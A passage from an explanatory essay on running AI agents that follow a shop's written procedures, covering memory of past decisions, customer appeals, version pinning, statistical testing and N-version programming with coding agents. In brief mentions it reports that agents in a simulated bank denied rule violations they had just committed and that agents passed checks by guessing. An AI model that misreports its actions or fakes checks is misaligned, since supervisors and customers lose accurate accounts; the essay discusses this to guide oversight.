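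An employee who is unsure can ask a colleague, and the answer usually affects how she handles the next case. An agent can ask a manager if the shop gives it a way to, but it may not remember the answer. According to Wang, Karpathy compares models to a coworker with amnesia and suggests that they keep written notes on what they learn. The shop could store the owner's past decisions and include the relevant ones in the model's input. The model could use them as something like precedent, though it would have to judge which earlier case was similar enough to follow.

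A customer who thinks an employee has misread the policy can also appeal to a supervisor, who can correct both the decision and the employee. The supervisor needs a truthful account of what happened, but in Huyut's simulated bank, agents that broke a rule often denied what they had just done. An appeal against an agent's decision should therefore start from the harness's log, and it should go to a person because a second run of the same model may repeat the mistake.

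People also notice when a procedure is wrong. Schabert and Peters cite research on organisations in which strict checklists made work more consistent but left workers less able to catch errors in the checklist. An agent that sees only one step at a time likewise works more consistently but is less able to catch errors in its procedure.

A model's mistakes can also affect more customers than an employee's. If one of ten employees misreads step 3, roughly a tenth of customers are affected, and another employee may notice. If the shop uses one model for everyone, a consistent misreading affects every customer in the same situation. However, the owner can test the model on the same difficult case a hundred times before customers use it, while an employee would not tolerate that much repetition.

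### Testing a program

Fixing the model version is the simplest precaution. Providers offer dated versions, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, and a company that keeps using one avoids the changes in default behavior that updates can bring. The evidence for doing this is indirect, because it shows that updates change results but doesn't compare companies that did and didn't fix their versions. Fixing the version doesn't prevent ordinary run-to-run variation or changes in the harness. It also means missing improvements as large as the recent ones on the banking tasks, so it is better used to choose when to update than to avoid updating.

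When the shop updates, it should rerun its tests, because a newer model can do worse. Schabert and Peters quote earlier results from SOP-Bench in which Claude 4 Opus completed 72.4% of tasks and the later Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 63.3%. Opus is the larger of the two lines, so the gap may reflect model size as well as release date.

A total score is a poor way to detect a small decline. Suppose an update lowers the share of customers handled correctly from 95% to 90%. With 50 test runs of each version, the typical error in the measured difference is about 5 points, as large as the decline itself. The shop would need about 430 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Testing a single strict rule takes far fewer runs, because one violation is enough to show that something is wrong. If the new version skipped the manager's approval for 10% of large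 refunds, 30 test refunds would have a 96% chance of revealing at least one violation.

The tests should examine the log as well as the final result. Otherwise an agent could pass by guessing, as many did when they were supposed to be checking businesses. *MANTRA* (2026) describes software that turns a written manual and a list of tools into tests of this kind, and reports 285 tests produced this way in six areas. This could save a lot of work, but the owner would still need to check that the generated tests reflect what the shop wants, because a test of "recent" has to specify a number of days.

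The shop can also run the program on several companies' models before using it. If they disagree, the owner should look for an unclear line, though disagreement is an imprecise sign of one. This check costs little and can reveal a problem before anyone has decided on the right answer. It is much less informative when the models agree.

### When models agree and are wrong

Engineers had a similar hope for software in the 1970s. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. If three programs each fail on 10% of inputs and their failures are independent, at least two fail on the same input only 2.8% of the time. The method helps much less if the teams make the same mistakes.

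The shop could do something similar by asking three models whether a lamp is damaged. The table assumes that each model is wrong 10% of the time and can answer only yes or no.

| Overlap between the models' errors | Majority is wrong (%) | Wrong when all three agree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| All three share half of their errors | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| All three share all of their errors | 10.0 | 10.0 |

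In the middle row, all three models are wrong on the same 5% of cases, and their other errors are independent. Requiring a unanimous answer then protects no better than a majority vote, because all three models give the same wrong answer in the shared cases.

In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They then ran the programs on a million random inputs. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, when independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases.

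*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using the original specification, 23 models in five harnesses, and three programming languages, for 69 attempts. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed an initial screen of 200 tests and went on to the million inputs, where 27 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many pairs of programs written by different harnesses, or in different languages, failed on exactly the same inputs.

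The most common mistake occurred when programs had to find the smallest circle that contains three points. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger than necessary when the points form a long, flat triangle. This is an error in geometry, and Ron and colleagues trace only a smaller group of failures to ambiguous wording, so their analysis doesn't fully support their claim that most of the errors came from weaknesses in the specification. Models can therefore agree on a wrong answer even when the text is clear.

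Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. Without it, the average program failed on 173 inputs, so adding two more programs to a typical one helped fairly modestly. Voting protects well against one unreliable model but does little when several models make the same mistake.

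These agents wrote code once, and agents that interpret English on every run may share errors to a different degree. Models learn from overlapping collections of text, which is some reason to expect shared errors here too. For instance, the three models that Cao tested on an ambiguous airline rule mostly agreed with each other but almost never matched the official answer. Their reading may have been the more natural one, but no one could tell from their agreement what the airline had meant.

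Human training creates the same problem. Ron and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work suggesting that programmers with a similar education tend to misinterpret a specification in the same way. Shared training makes a company's employees more predictable, but it also makes them less likely to catch each other's mistakes. Similarly, if three models all read "recent" as 30 days when the owner meant 14, only the owner can correct them.
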